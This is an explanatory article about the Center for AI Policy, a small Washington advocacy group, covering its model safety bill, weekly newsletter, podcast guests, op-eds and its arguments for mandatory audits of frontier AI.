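# The Center for AI Policy's newsletter, podcast, opinion articles and research reports, 2023–2025

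## The Center for AI Policy and the readers it wanted to reach

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. It operated from June 2023 until mid-2025, when it ran out of money. Its staff drafted a model bill, wrote a weekly newsletter, opinion articles, memos, research reports and comments to federal agencies, and recorded a podcast. They wrote mainly for congressional staffers, who research issues, meet with advocates and advise members and committees on bills.

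Four volunteers who had never worked in politics launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). Thomas Larsen, then chief executive, wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (2023) that its focus was building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. He wanted a federal authority to monitor hardware and license advanced systems, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for extreme harms. Much of the founding team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, took over as executive director, and most of CAIP's public reasoning about its work comes from him. He was a Harvard-trained lawyer who had litigated product safety cases, advised homeless shelters on federal regulations and done some data science.

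CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year. It did not reach ten until January 2025 and never had more than that.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4), a US non-profit that may lobby without the limits set on charities but whose donors get no tax deduction. It could therefore publish a bill and openly urge Congress to pass it. Its press releases called it "a nonpartisan research organization" that worked through policy development and advocacy. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, written for donors, stated its primary goal more bluntly, as persuading Congress to pass AI safety legislation. The research reports are best read with that goal in mind.

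### What it asked of Congress

CAIP was concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. Green-Lowe named three dangers: bioweapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the gradual loss of human control over important decisions. CAIP's main response was model legislation, a complete draft bill that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt. CAIP posted the text online in March 2024 as the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and formally announced it on April 9 in its *Release* (2024). A revised version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), came out a year later.

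The 2025 bill centered on a permit. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), a company that had spent at least $1 billion training a general-purpose system would need independent auditors to certify, before deployment, that the safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing the permit. The bill exempted developers below the threshold and developers of narrow AI with limited uses.

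Auditors already tested some frontier models in 2025, but only because the developers let them. Green-Lowe complained that auditors often saw a preview version, in a hurry, and had no leverage if they disliked what they found. Legally requiring developers to pass an audit would give auditors some leverage.

The rest of the bill covered what an audit would miss:

- **Liability.** Model developers, plug-in makers and users who together caused a catastrophe would be jointly liable, so that a developer could not push the blame onto a business partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and groups of victims could sue once their tangible damages reached $1 billion. Green-Lowe's reasoning was that a regulator will never know everything a company knows about its own model, so the company needs a financial motive to act on what it knows.
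- **Chips and data centers.** The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were. Wholesalers selling at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would report it.
- **Emergency powers.** The government could step in while an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, under procedures fixed in advance, with compensation for innocent parties.

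The 2025 revision relied more on private auditors and less on administrative law than the 2024 text. Green-Lowe said openly that the aim was to make the scheme more Republican-friendly.

CAIP's language had also changed, more than its position had. In 2023 the group talked about a stop button, but in the April 2025 announcement Green-Lowe said, "We're not trying to stop AI progress." He still wanted the government to be able to halt AI development if it decided to, and he defended chip monitoring partly because officials cannot pause anything if they do not know where the chips are. But when he raised a ban or pause with staffers, he got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while mandatory audits got him invited back. CAIP chose the proposal its readers would consider, though Green-Lowe granted that a global moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and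 enforce it.

Even audits were at the edge of what Congress would discuss, so CAIP also kept a shorter list of proposals. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) presented cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection as measures Congress might manage in a short election-year calendar. *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) kept all three subjects. It called on Congress to protect AI employees who report that their company has broken the law, dropped a public safety commitment or built a model that could cause critical harm. For cybersecurity, it proposed programs to bring researchers and AI companies together and a requirement that the companies report incidents. For emergency preparedness, it proposed that the government prepare for built-in safeguards to fail, and that companies training the most powerful models write minimum safety plans and share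 them with officials.

### How publishing was supposed to help lobbying

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe (2025) argued that good policy ideas do not spread by themselves. He described the expected value of AI governance work as something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, raising Q achieves almost nothing.

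Green-Lowe argued that P is low by default, partly because AI companies oppose regulation and partly because staffers are busy. To illustrate the second point, he described a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for an area such as technology and telecoms. If that area includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour. Because the staffer is also fielding messages from the boss and an angry constituent during that hour, Green-Lowe estimated that only 20 or 30 minutes would go to thinking and writing.

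That figure is the time for one AI safety proposal, but a former colleague later repeated it as the time a staffer has for AI altogether, a much bleaker claim than the original calculation supports. Green-Lowe chose round numbers for illustration, and the staffers who matter most here, those who handle AI for a key committee, surely don't split their time evenly. He said his team had half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate, which comes to about two hours a year for CAIP alone. Still, a recent political science graduate with six subjects to cover seems unlikely to read a long paper on AI audits.

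Staffers who cannot evaluate every proposal have to decide whose proposals deserve the time, and organizations they know from the press have an advantage. Green-Lowe allowed that some staffers change their minds directly because of an article, but he thought the more important effect of publishing was that staffers who had read about CAIP in the news were "more likely to see our policy proposals as credible and important". They would then agree to meet and arrive with an open mind, and CAIP would do its persuading in the meeting.

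He also did not expect the meeting to produce a law that year. He wanted staffers to find CAIP's proposals familiar and serious, so that if a disaster or a mass movement pushed Congress to act, a detailed plan and relationships would already be in place. He believed advocates had wasted one such opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but nobody in the AI safety movement had a concrete bill to offer.

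The argument is plausible, but it rests on a lobbyist's experience, which Green-Lowe wrote up while asking readers for donations. It also applies much better to earned media, where an independent outlet has decided that the group is worth quoting, than to posts on CAIP's own website. No outsider has made that judgment about those posts, so it is less clear why they should impress a staffer.

Green-Lowe thought that a policy argument had to be cut down to a two-page handout with color graphs or, better, to a vivid anecdote told in person. If he was right, few staffers would read CAIP's long research reports, and the reports' main use would have been as proof, alongside the handout, that CAIP had done the work. CAIP did package its bill for busy readers. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) offered a two-page summary, a section-by-section explainer, a policy brief and a cost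 estimate along with the full text, and invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it.

### Which product was for whom

CAIP's most important readers were congressional staffers, but it also wrote for AI policy specialists, journalists and constituents who might influence them. It sent its filings to federal agencies.

| Product | Main readers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model legislation | Congressional offices and committee staff | Text to adopt or adapt |
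| Action Plan and handouts | Offices wanting a smaller step that year | Three specific requests |
| Research reports | Staffers, often alongside a panel on the same subject | Background and recommendations |
| *AI Policy Weekly* (newsletter) | AI policy professionals | Keeping up with the field |
| CAIP podcast | People following AI and US policy | Interviews with experts |
| Press releases and some memos | Journalists | Reactions ready to quote |
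| Op-eds and blog posts | The wider public, and staffers who came across them | Making the risks familiar |
| Administrative filings | Federal agencies | Comments on rules and guidance |

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) named the intended audience for some of its publications and events. *AI Policy Weekly 76* opens by addressing "U.S. AI policy professionals", a group that includes think-tank analysts, agency officials and other advocates as well as staffers. On its publications page, CAIP recommended the Action Plan to congressional offices as "shovel-ready", a place to start while support for the larger bill grew. It described its Hill briefings, which were panel discussions on Capitol Hill, as events for House and Senate staff.

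The podcast's intended audience is less clear. The Center for AI Policy's *About this podcast* describes the show's subject as the strategic landscape of AI and its implications for US policy, but does not specify who should listen.

The Center for AI Policy reached out to journalists partly to reach other audiences through them. On its press page, it spoke of making a dense, technical topic accessible and listed coverage in the New York Times, Politico, Fortune, Fox News and The Hill, as well as on local television and radio. People who work in Congress read Politico and The Hill, so a quotation there could have the effect Green-Lowe described. Local broadcasts reached voters, and he had noticed that congressional offices pay attention when their own constituents raise a subject.

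The opinion posts covered the widest range of subjects. Some dealt with a single Senate confirmation hearing, others with Super Bowl advertisements or horror films. The lighter ones were plainly meant for general readers, but CAIP published many of them on its own site, which those readers had little reason to visit.

### The people who produced it

The communications team had three members. Marc Ross, the communications director, handled the press. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Marc Ross*, he had worked for 25 years in national media and political campaigns, including several Republican presidential campaigns. That background must have been useful to a group trying to look nonpartisan. Ross left in May 2025 to write a book on globalization.

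Jakub Kraus founded and ran the weekly newsletter and the podcast. He joined the staff in 2023 as chief operating officer and later became technical content lead. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Jakub Kraus*, he had a degree in data science and mathematics, had been a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, and had taught online courses on AI safety. He also organized many of the center's events for congressional staff, including panels.

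Iván Torres was a community organizer, and writing was a small part of his job. The Center for AI Policy's *Iván Torres* describes his job as mobilizing constituents and other supporters behind CAIP's priorities. He also wrote an opinion piece on AI and sports betting. Green-Lowe counted him with communications, while the funding appeal listed him with the lobbyists. In a group of ten, there was little separation between the two. The policy staff produced much of the longer writing, including Claudia Wilson, an economist by training, and Joe Kwon, a computer scientist.

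### The output by May 2025

According to a tally Green-Lowe published in May 2025, CAIP had produced 122 blog posts, 70 weekly newsletters, 16 podcast episodes, 14 research papers and 13 administrative filings. Independent outlets had featured it in 46 pieces, and its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

The first five figures add up to 235 items in just under two years, or more than two a week, from a staff that averaged about six full-time positions. CAIP published about five items itself for each of the 46 pieces of earned media it received. The number of separate texts may be lower than 235, because CAIP also posted on its own site some op-eds that had run elsewhere, and Green-Lowe did not say how he had counted those. The meetings averaged roughly fifty a quarter. If CAIP did see most of the relevant staff every quarter, either that group was small or the quarterly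 meetings began late, once the lobbyists were in place.

All of these are CAIP's own numbers, from an appeal for donations, and two of them can be compared with what it published. The podcast figure is consistent with *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last regular issue, in which Kraus was still promising episode 17. The newsletter figure looks rounded or slightly out of date, since the issue for the week of May 20 was number 76.

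## The weekly newsletter and the podcast

CAIP published *AI Policy Weekly* free on Substack. Kraus, who wrote most of it, started it in December 2023 under the name *3-Shot Learning*. Each issue covered three developments, and the name was a pun on few-shot learning, the machine-learning term for picking up a task from a handful of examples, or "shots", instead of thousands.

CAIP later switched to the plainer title. In the last regular issue, Kraus mentioned the old title, adding only "IYKYK" (if you know, you know). Many congressional staffers presumably did not understand it, which would have been reason enough for the change.

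Reletter's directory entry for *AI Policy Weekly* lists 78 posts, which matches 77 numbered issues and one later recommendation. Kraus kept to his weekly schedule. Issue 15 covered Nvidia's annual conference in March 2024, and issue 67 came out during the conference a year later.

### Issue 67

Issue 67 led with the White House's AI action plan, which President Trump had told officials to write by July 22, 2025. The public had sent in more than 8,000 responses by the March 15 deadline. Most were still private, but a few dozen organizations had published theirs. The Center for AI Policy chose one proposal from each of 24 organizations, including itself, and presented it in a sentence or two, usually quoted directly.

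CAIP's own proposal came first. It wanted the government to recognize frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector, as a way of gathering data on cyber incidents. The other 23 organizations wanted very different things:

- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit worried about catastrophic risk, asked for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control.
- The Abundance Institute, which is much friendlier to industry, wanted the Attorney General to prepare to support a private lawsuit against state AI regulation. Kraus explained that the suit would treat such rules as unconstitutional barriers to interstate commerce.
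- Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted any lab with a state-of-the-art model and a government contract to demonstrate robust safeguards against the creation of bioweapons.
- The Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts.
- OpenAI asked for coordinated global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, while the Center for a New American Security wanted regular talks with China about AI security.
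- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted agencies to give notice and invite comment before adopting AI tools that inform their decisions.

Kraus did not rank or dispute these proposals. A staffer could read the list in a few minutes and learn what each group wanted, including groups that would have fought CAIP's bill. The list also helped CAIP, a group of ten people, by showing it at the top of the same page as OpenAI, Google and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

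The second story had no obvious connection with CAIP's goals. The gaming platform Roblox had released Cube 3D, which turns a typed description such as "orange safety cone" into a 3D object. It breaks shapes into small pieces of data and predicts the next piece, much as a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Kraus reported that over 85 million people used Roblox each day, for an average of 2.4 hours each. He remarked that virtual worlds were becoming as easy to create as to imagine, but didn't ask Congress for anything.

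The third story was about cheating in schools. Kraus summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation in which a 17-year-old admitted using chatbots for dozens of assignments and getting caught once. The Journal's reporters also tested detection software, which flagged a piece of ChatGPT's writing but passed it as human after another program reworded it. Kraus added an experiment at a British university, where researchers secretly submitted AI-written exam answers and markers missed 94% of them. Besides this reporting, he gave his own opinion that AI companies "largely deflect responsibility", and the only company response he quoted came from one person on OpenAI's education team. He ended the story with a link to CAIP's research report on AI in education.

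Below the stories, CAIP openly promoted its work. It advertised a panel on AI and cybersecurity, with a live demonstration of an AI agent that carries out targeted phishing. It announced a letter urging the White House budget office to keep and improve its rules on testing AI models before the government buys them. It also linked to a comment on draft federal guidance about misuse, a staff blog post, and an article in Just Security, an outside publication, that mentioned CAIP's recommendations. The issue ended with a quotation from the chief executive of the investment firm Bridgewater on preparing for AI.

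A reader who stopped after the third story would have seen one CAIP proposal among 24, one loaded sentence and one link. That was restrained for a lobbying group, and probably necessary, because people who follow AI policy for a living would soon stop opening a weekly sales pitch.

### The last regular issue

In issue 77, at the end of May 2025, Kraus skipped the usual news and wrote about the "core beliefs informing CAIP's perspective on AI". He wrote that AI was already very capable, that enormous spending on hardware would make it more capable, and that Congress had not prepared.

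To show how capable AI was, he listed 32 things it could do. The serious examples included solving International Math Olympiad problems at silver-medal level, predicting the 3D structure of large biological molecules, consulting with patients by text about as well as board-certified primary care doctors, and doing what he called "simplistic" AI research, from the idea to the written paper. Others were for fun, such as preserving Darth Vader's voice, tasting whether a drink was still fresh, and playing Pokémon Red.

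Kraus wanted policymakers to start by understanding what AI could already do and where it was heading. But the list doesn't explain how AI's capabilities could become dangerous, and hardly any of its 32 entries bear directly on the catastrophes CAIP feared. A staffer could accept every entry and conclude that AI is useful and should get more funding.

The hardware theme has more of an argument in it. Kraus explained that models improve when developers use more computing power to process more data, and that the same power lets engineers run more experiments and so find better training methods. In 2012, researchers had trained one of the world's best models on two chips. By 2025 the top models needed tens of thousands. He then gave figures for the money going in:

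| Who | What Kraus reported |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $39.1 billion in data center revenue in one quarter, up from $3.3 billion just over three years earlier |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Plans for over $300 billion of capital spending in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Stargate Project | An intention to invest $500 billion over four years |
| TSMC, which makes Nvidia's best chips | Plans for $165 billion of new US facilities |
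| European Union | An initiative to mobilize €200 billion |
| Bank of China | At least ¥1 trillion ($137 billion) over five years |

Nvidia's revenue, which had grown nearly twelvefold, is the best evidence here because customers had actually paid it. Most of the other figures were announcements. The plans and pledges, including €109 billion for France, come to roughly $1.4 trillion, and some may overlap, so the "Trillions of Dollars" in Kraus's heading slightly overstated his own list, though the upward trend was still clear. Kraus also cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028.

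On legislation, Kraus reviewed the laws Congress had passed since the newsletter began. They covered subjects such as nuclear power, environmental reviews for chip factories, autonomous flight, TikTok, sexual images published without consent and some defense programs. He contrasted these with eight bipartisan bills that CAIP had endorsed but Congress had not passed, and then with CAIP's own model bill. The eight included protection for AI whistleblowers, better screening of synthetic DNA orders and a requirement for location verification on exported AI chips. He wrote that Congress should pass them "without delay". In issue 67, his appeals had appeared in other parts of the email, but in this issue he concluded with one.

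He ended with a quotation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that had already appeared in issue 4: "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." Kraus took it as support for CAIP's view that the most powerful AI companies need better incentives to prevent catastrophes. The liability rules in CAIP's bill are based on the same reasoning.

### The podcast and its guests

The Center for AI Policy released 17 numbered interviews on the CAIP podcast, about one a month for most of 2024 and then one every two months in 2025. Most lasted between 45 and 75 minutes. The shortest known episode is 36 minutes, and the longest, *Tamay Besiroglu on the Trends Driving Past and Future AI Progress* (2024), is an hour and 43 minutes.

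CAIP posted transcripts on Substack, so people without time to listen could read the interviews. AI software produced the transcripts and people checked them. CAIP also added reading lists, and the one for *Ellen P. Goodman on AI Accountability Policy* included one of CAIP's own articles alongside outside reports.

The Center for AI Policy's *Sitemap* for 2024 and the later listings give the full set of guests, grouped here by theme:

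| Theme | Guests, with episode numbers |
|---|---|
| Technical trends and safety research | Thomas Larsen on measuring and evaluating AI (1); Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI on what drives progress (8); Stephen Casper of MIT on safety research (10) |
| Law and liability | Jason Green-Lowe on liability (6); Ellen P. Goodman of Rutgers Law School on accountability (11); Michael K. Cohen of UC Berkeley on regulating advanced agents (12) |
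| National security | Mark Beall on US security (2); Jeffrey Ladish on cyberattacks (5); Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security on China (15) |
| Government and the economy | Sam Hammond on modernizing government (4); Nick Whitaker of the Manhattan Institute on policy principles (13); Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia on jobs (14) |
| Public and expert opinion | Daniel Colson on the American public (3); Katja Grace on a survey of AI researchers (7) |
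| Company conduct | Kelsey Piper of Vox on OpenAI's exit documents (9) |
| Forecasting and superintelligence | Gabe Alfour of Conjecture (16); Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (17) |

The podcast had a respectable range of guests for a small group, though it leaned toward people who already worried about advanced AI. No guest represented a leading AI developer, and two, Larsen and Green-Lowe, were from CAIP itself.

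The Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe on Legal Liability for AI Harms* came out on April 29, 2024, less than three weeks after CAIP announced its first model bill. Kraus and Green-Lowe spent 44 minutes discussing who is legally accountable when AI causes harm, how the law enforces that accountability and how Congress might improve or clarify the rules. CAIP had wanted stricter liability since its launch, and Kraus was interviewing his own boss, so the episode is better treated as an explanation of CAIP's position than as a test of it.

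The Center for AI Policy's podcast episode *Kelsey Piper on the OpenAI Exit Documents Incident* (2024) covered a story Piper had reported herself. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying she had seen an agreement that forbade former OpenAI staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (company shares an employee has already earned), but he conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it and said he was embarrassed. According to a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms.

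Kraus and Piper discussed how unreasonable OpenAI's conduct had been and why it mattered more widely. The subject was relevant to CAIP's request that Congress protect AI employees who report dangers, because people who risk losing their shares if they criticize a company are unlikely to warn anyone about it.

### How hard Kraus pushed

Whitaker's interview is a better test, because he came from a conservative think tank and was more optimistic than CAIP about what an American lead in AI could achieve. CAIP released it on November 25, 2024, less than three weeks after Trump's election victory, when it had good reason to want Republican listeners.

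In the Center for AI Policy's *Nick Whitaker on AI Policy Principles*, Whitaker argued that the United States should stay ahead in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks. He said a lead would let the country set the rules for everyone else and give developers time to work on safety, instead of racing China and neglecting the problem of control.

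Kraus asked what happens after the US gets there. He pointed out that rivals might be only months or a few years behind, and that AI was already speeding up software work and chip design. If AI squeezed as much change as the world has seen since 1800 into the few years before others caught up, the result could be very unstable.

Whitaker answered that other countries lack America's companies and talent, so they would struggle to catch up unless they stole the technology. That made security his top priority for the coming year. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the whole system, whereas a spy who steals the blueprints for a bomb still has to build it. If a country pursued AGI recklessly, the US could sabotage the project, as it had sabotaged Iran's nuclear program with the Stuxnet computer worm.

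Kraus disputed the nuclear comparison, arguing that only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, while computing keeps getting cheaper, developers keep finding ways to make smaller models, and an algorithm can be passed on by word of mouth. Whitaker accepted this but still thought the first country to reach AGI could set the norms and use AI to find backdoors in foreign data centers and shut the centers down "without any deaths".

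Kraus pressed Whitaker again, bringing up nuclear near misses, bioweapons and drone swarms, and said that over the decades somebody would work out how to write the right code. Whitaker suggested vaccines, missile and drone defenses, and international institutions backed by AGI, and agreed that the situation would be precarious. Kraus then moved on to the present.

These were good questions, and Whitaker never fully answered them. His case depends on the lead lasting, and Kraus asked what happens when it shrinks. Neither considered how a nuclear-armed government would react to another country disabling its data centers, which seems like an obvious problem with the plan.

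The two were closer on near-term policy. Whitaker wanted security rules to tighten as models became more dangerous, starting with the federal standard for sensitive but unclassified information and ending with security stricter than that of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies had penetrated. He had also proposed that the government's AI Safety Institute and private companies evaluate any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the level at which a proposed Commerce Department rule would require companies to report. If a model proved to be a significant military asset, export controls would cover its weights, access to it and the algorithmic secrets behind it.

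The proposed rule also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Kraus guessed that such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in a matter of weeks. That is about right, since it would take a million seconds at full speed, or just under twelve days.

They disagreed most about AI companions, such as chatbots that act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Whitaker said it was too early to know what the government should do. He thought it should do nothing for now and let people work out their own norms, as they had with phones at dinner, but he granted that action might make sense if people became completely cut off from family and friends. Kraus called the technology an abrupt departure, "almost like a second species", that could take over human roles, such as reading bedtime stories to children.

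Kraus was an informed and persistent but polite interviewer. He never brought up CAIP's bill, even when the conversation turned to evaluations, where it would have fitted easily.

The Center for AI Policy's *A Playbook for AI* (2024) is a blog post based on the podcast conversation with Kraus, a conservative policy expert, which CAIP had released two days earlier. The post accepted trial and error in recruiting AI experts to government, where mistakes do little harm, but not in products that affect "the fundamental human psyche". It warned that AI companions exploit people's deepest vulnerabilities and could one day use that access to control them, which goes well beyond anything Kraus had said. Unlike the podcast, it ended by calling on Congress to pass two bills, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act.

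Alfour was the guest on episode 16. According to Clearer Thinking, another podcast that interviewed him, he became increasingly concerned about catastrophic risk after using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. He and Kraus talked for 81 minutes, more than twice as long as Whitaker had, about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the limits of technology, loss of control, racing and international treaties. Kraus had hardly discussed treaties with Whitaker, who wanted America to win first and set terms later.

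### After CAIP closed

The Center for AI Policy released its final podcast episode, with Wildeford on forecasting, in early June 2025, after announcing that it was closing. Later that month it sent newsletter subscribers one more post, recommending a newsletter called *The Output* and saying that its own situation was still evolving.

Kraus had hoped to keep publishing similar analysis under his own name. After his time at the Center for AI Policy, he was a Tarbell fellow, writing about AI for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He then returned to the Center for AI Safety as an associate editor.

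## Opinion articles, memos and research reports

CAIP argued more openly in its articles than Kraus did in the newsletter. It campaigned for SB 1047, a California safety bill, with three kinds of writing in six weeks. The bill would have required companies that spent over $100 million on training a model to adopt basic safety protocols and keep the ability to shut down a harmful system.

In early September 2024, CAIP organized an open letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organizations joined. According to CAIP's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), the letter responded to claims that it was too early to regulate AI and that the bill would hurt startups and open-source developers. The answer on startups was that a company that can spend $100 million on one model is not small.

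After Newsom vetoed the bill, CAIP issued a press statement, a form that gives journalists a position and quotations in time for their deadlines. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) contains two quotations from Green-Lowe, a claim that 77% of Californians supported the bill, and the names of three eminent computer scientists who also supported it. CAIP accused Newsom of putting "corporate interests and Big Tech" ahead of public safety.

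Two weeks later, CAIP responded to a *Financial Times* editorial on the veto. In its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re: SB 1047* (2024), CAIP agreed with the newspaper that federal rules would be better, but said states could not wait for a Congress busy with an election. It also opposed regulating only "high-risk environments", because companies can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Its example was a translation model that ends up controlling the power grid and weapons systems. The letter doesn't explain how that would happen, so the example probably didn't persuade skeptical readers. CAIP took several sentences about the bill almost unchanged from its press statement, which helps explain how fewer than ten people wrote so much.

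CAIP's memos were usually short lists of points for a scheduled event, such as a presidential debate. On January 28, 2025, it published one for the Senate hearing of Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. CAIP's *Memo* (2025) proposed five questions, on global AI standards, the government's AI Safety Institute, whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning. The last three restated CAIP's 2025 Action Plan as questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, did the same in Haykel's *Want Insight into AI Policy Under President Trump?*, which offered four questions.

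The hearing was the next day, so senators' staff had little time to use the memo. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Nominee Promises Increased Domestic AI Production*, some of the senators' questions were about export controls and intellectual property, neither of which was on CAIP's list. Lutnick promised less regulation.

Op-eds needed an outside editor's approval. Green-Lowe published one in The Hill in January 2025 about the House AI task force. *Hill Op-Ed*, the Center for AI Policy's summary for its own readers, criticizes the task force's 273-page report for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, ran Wilson's *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) and, in January 2025, an article on protecting musicians.

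The Center for AI Policy's blog posts had no outside editor, which shows in their informal language. *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* criticizes congressional delay with the line "We're throwing away our shot!", adapted from a song in the musical *Hamilton*, and then asks for the three modest measures in the Action Plan.

### Why CAIP did not trust voluntary promises

Across these forms, CAIP kept returning to the argument that Congress had to make safety audits compulsory. Green-Lowe gave the fullest version in his May 2025 appeal for funds:

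1. AI companies gain money and attention by releasing products quickly, so a company that slows down for safety loses ground.
2. Voluntary standards therefore protect the public only if every major developer keeps to them, and a single holdout can release something dangerous.
3. Companies have already broken promises at no financial cost. OpenAI, he wrote, went back on a commitment to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.
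4. Only Congress can bind all the American companies durably, because a new president can cancel an executive order and Washington can override a state.

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from one company, though the company's promise was unusually specific. The fourth premise looked stronger after Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. But someone could accept all four premises and still doubt that anyone knows what an audit should look for.

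The most serious objection was that there was too little evidence to legislate. In *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, Omaar (2024) replied to the same *Financial Times* editorial as CAIP and reached the opposite conclusion. The newspaper wanted lawmakers to clarify the bill's vague rules. CAIP wanted them to pass the rules quickly, while Omaar thought no rewording would help, because legislators did not know how AI harms would arise in practice.

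Business groups made cruder versions of the same point. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Green-Lowe answered the charge of duplication by saying that no federal law required developers to guard against catastrophe. The letter quoted in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* called the harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real", although that damage was also a forecast because the bill had not become law.

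After the veto, more people called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of them doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy replied in December 2024 with *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations*. He wrote that there was more science to do, but that it was not too early to start collecting reports from developers.

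This is a good reply because developers hold much of the relevant evidence, and a government that waits for it without asking them may wait a long time. Academic opinion later moved in a similar direction. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to speed up research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened.

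However, Green-Lowe's reply only justifies making companies report what they know. CAIP's model bill would also have let an office refuse a permit, which requires a standard for "safe enough". Such reports might eventually supply that standard but had not yet. The reply fits the Action Plan, in which safety plans are shared with officials, better than it fits the bill.

Legislators have so far preferred weaker requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But the Great American AI Act, a 2026 House discussion draft, would require a third-party assessment before release, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but warned that it might not pass soon.

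### The China report, from finding to recommendation

In almost any conversation about regulation, CAIP's staff also faced the objection that the United States must not lose to China. CAIP's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) describes this as a line people use to end the discussion. CAIP thought zero-sum competition was dangerous, but it set that worry aside and asked whether America could still "win" with safety rules in place. It defined winning as leading in innovation, turning innovation into economic growth and having the better military technology.

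The policy under examination was compulsory testing of the most powerful models before public release. CAIP's case had one premise for each part of winning:

- **Innovation.** Testing would probably cost less than 0.5% of the upfront cost of training, too little to slow anyone down.
- **Growth.** Testing would make people trust AI more, so businesses would use it more.
- **Military strength.** Security agencies could arrange access to models before their public release, so the tests would not hold them back.

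In the Tech Policy Press op-ed, Wilson supported the first premise by estimating that a high-quality set of tests would cost around $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the roughly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson called this "back-of-the-napkin math" and argued that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. For a model at the bill's $1 billion threshold, the same tests would cost about 0.02% of that amount.

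The figure covers only testing and should not be mistaken for CAIP's separate cost estimate for the whole model bill.

A later estimate makes the low percentage more believable, but not the dollar figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* started from the budgets of two non-profits and allowed a company $25 million to do similar work itself, roughly a hundred times Wilson's figure. Training costs had risen so much that this was still about 0.1% of the likely cost of a future model. People at AI labs suggested 1%, because most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay.

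The underlying objection is to delay. Liccardo (2026) gave the usual version in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, warning that slower innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century". Green-Lowe replied that extra testing would make America lose the race only if a recklessly built superintelligence adopted its makers' values anyway and China was so close that three weeks of testing let it pull ahead. He thought both conditions were unlikely. He also expected the security rules in CAIP's bill to slow the leak of American technology to China, which could more than make up for the lost time.

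Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave some support to the last point in 2026. It argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if they stopped China from evading chip controls and from copying American models through their outputs. Anthropic has an obvious interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but if its estimate is even roughly right, three weeks is short compared with that lead.

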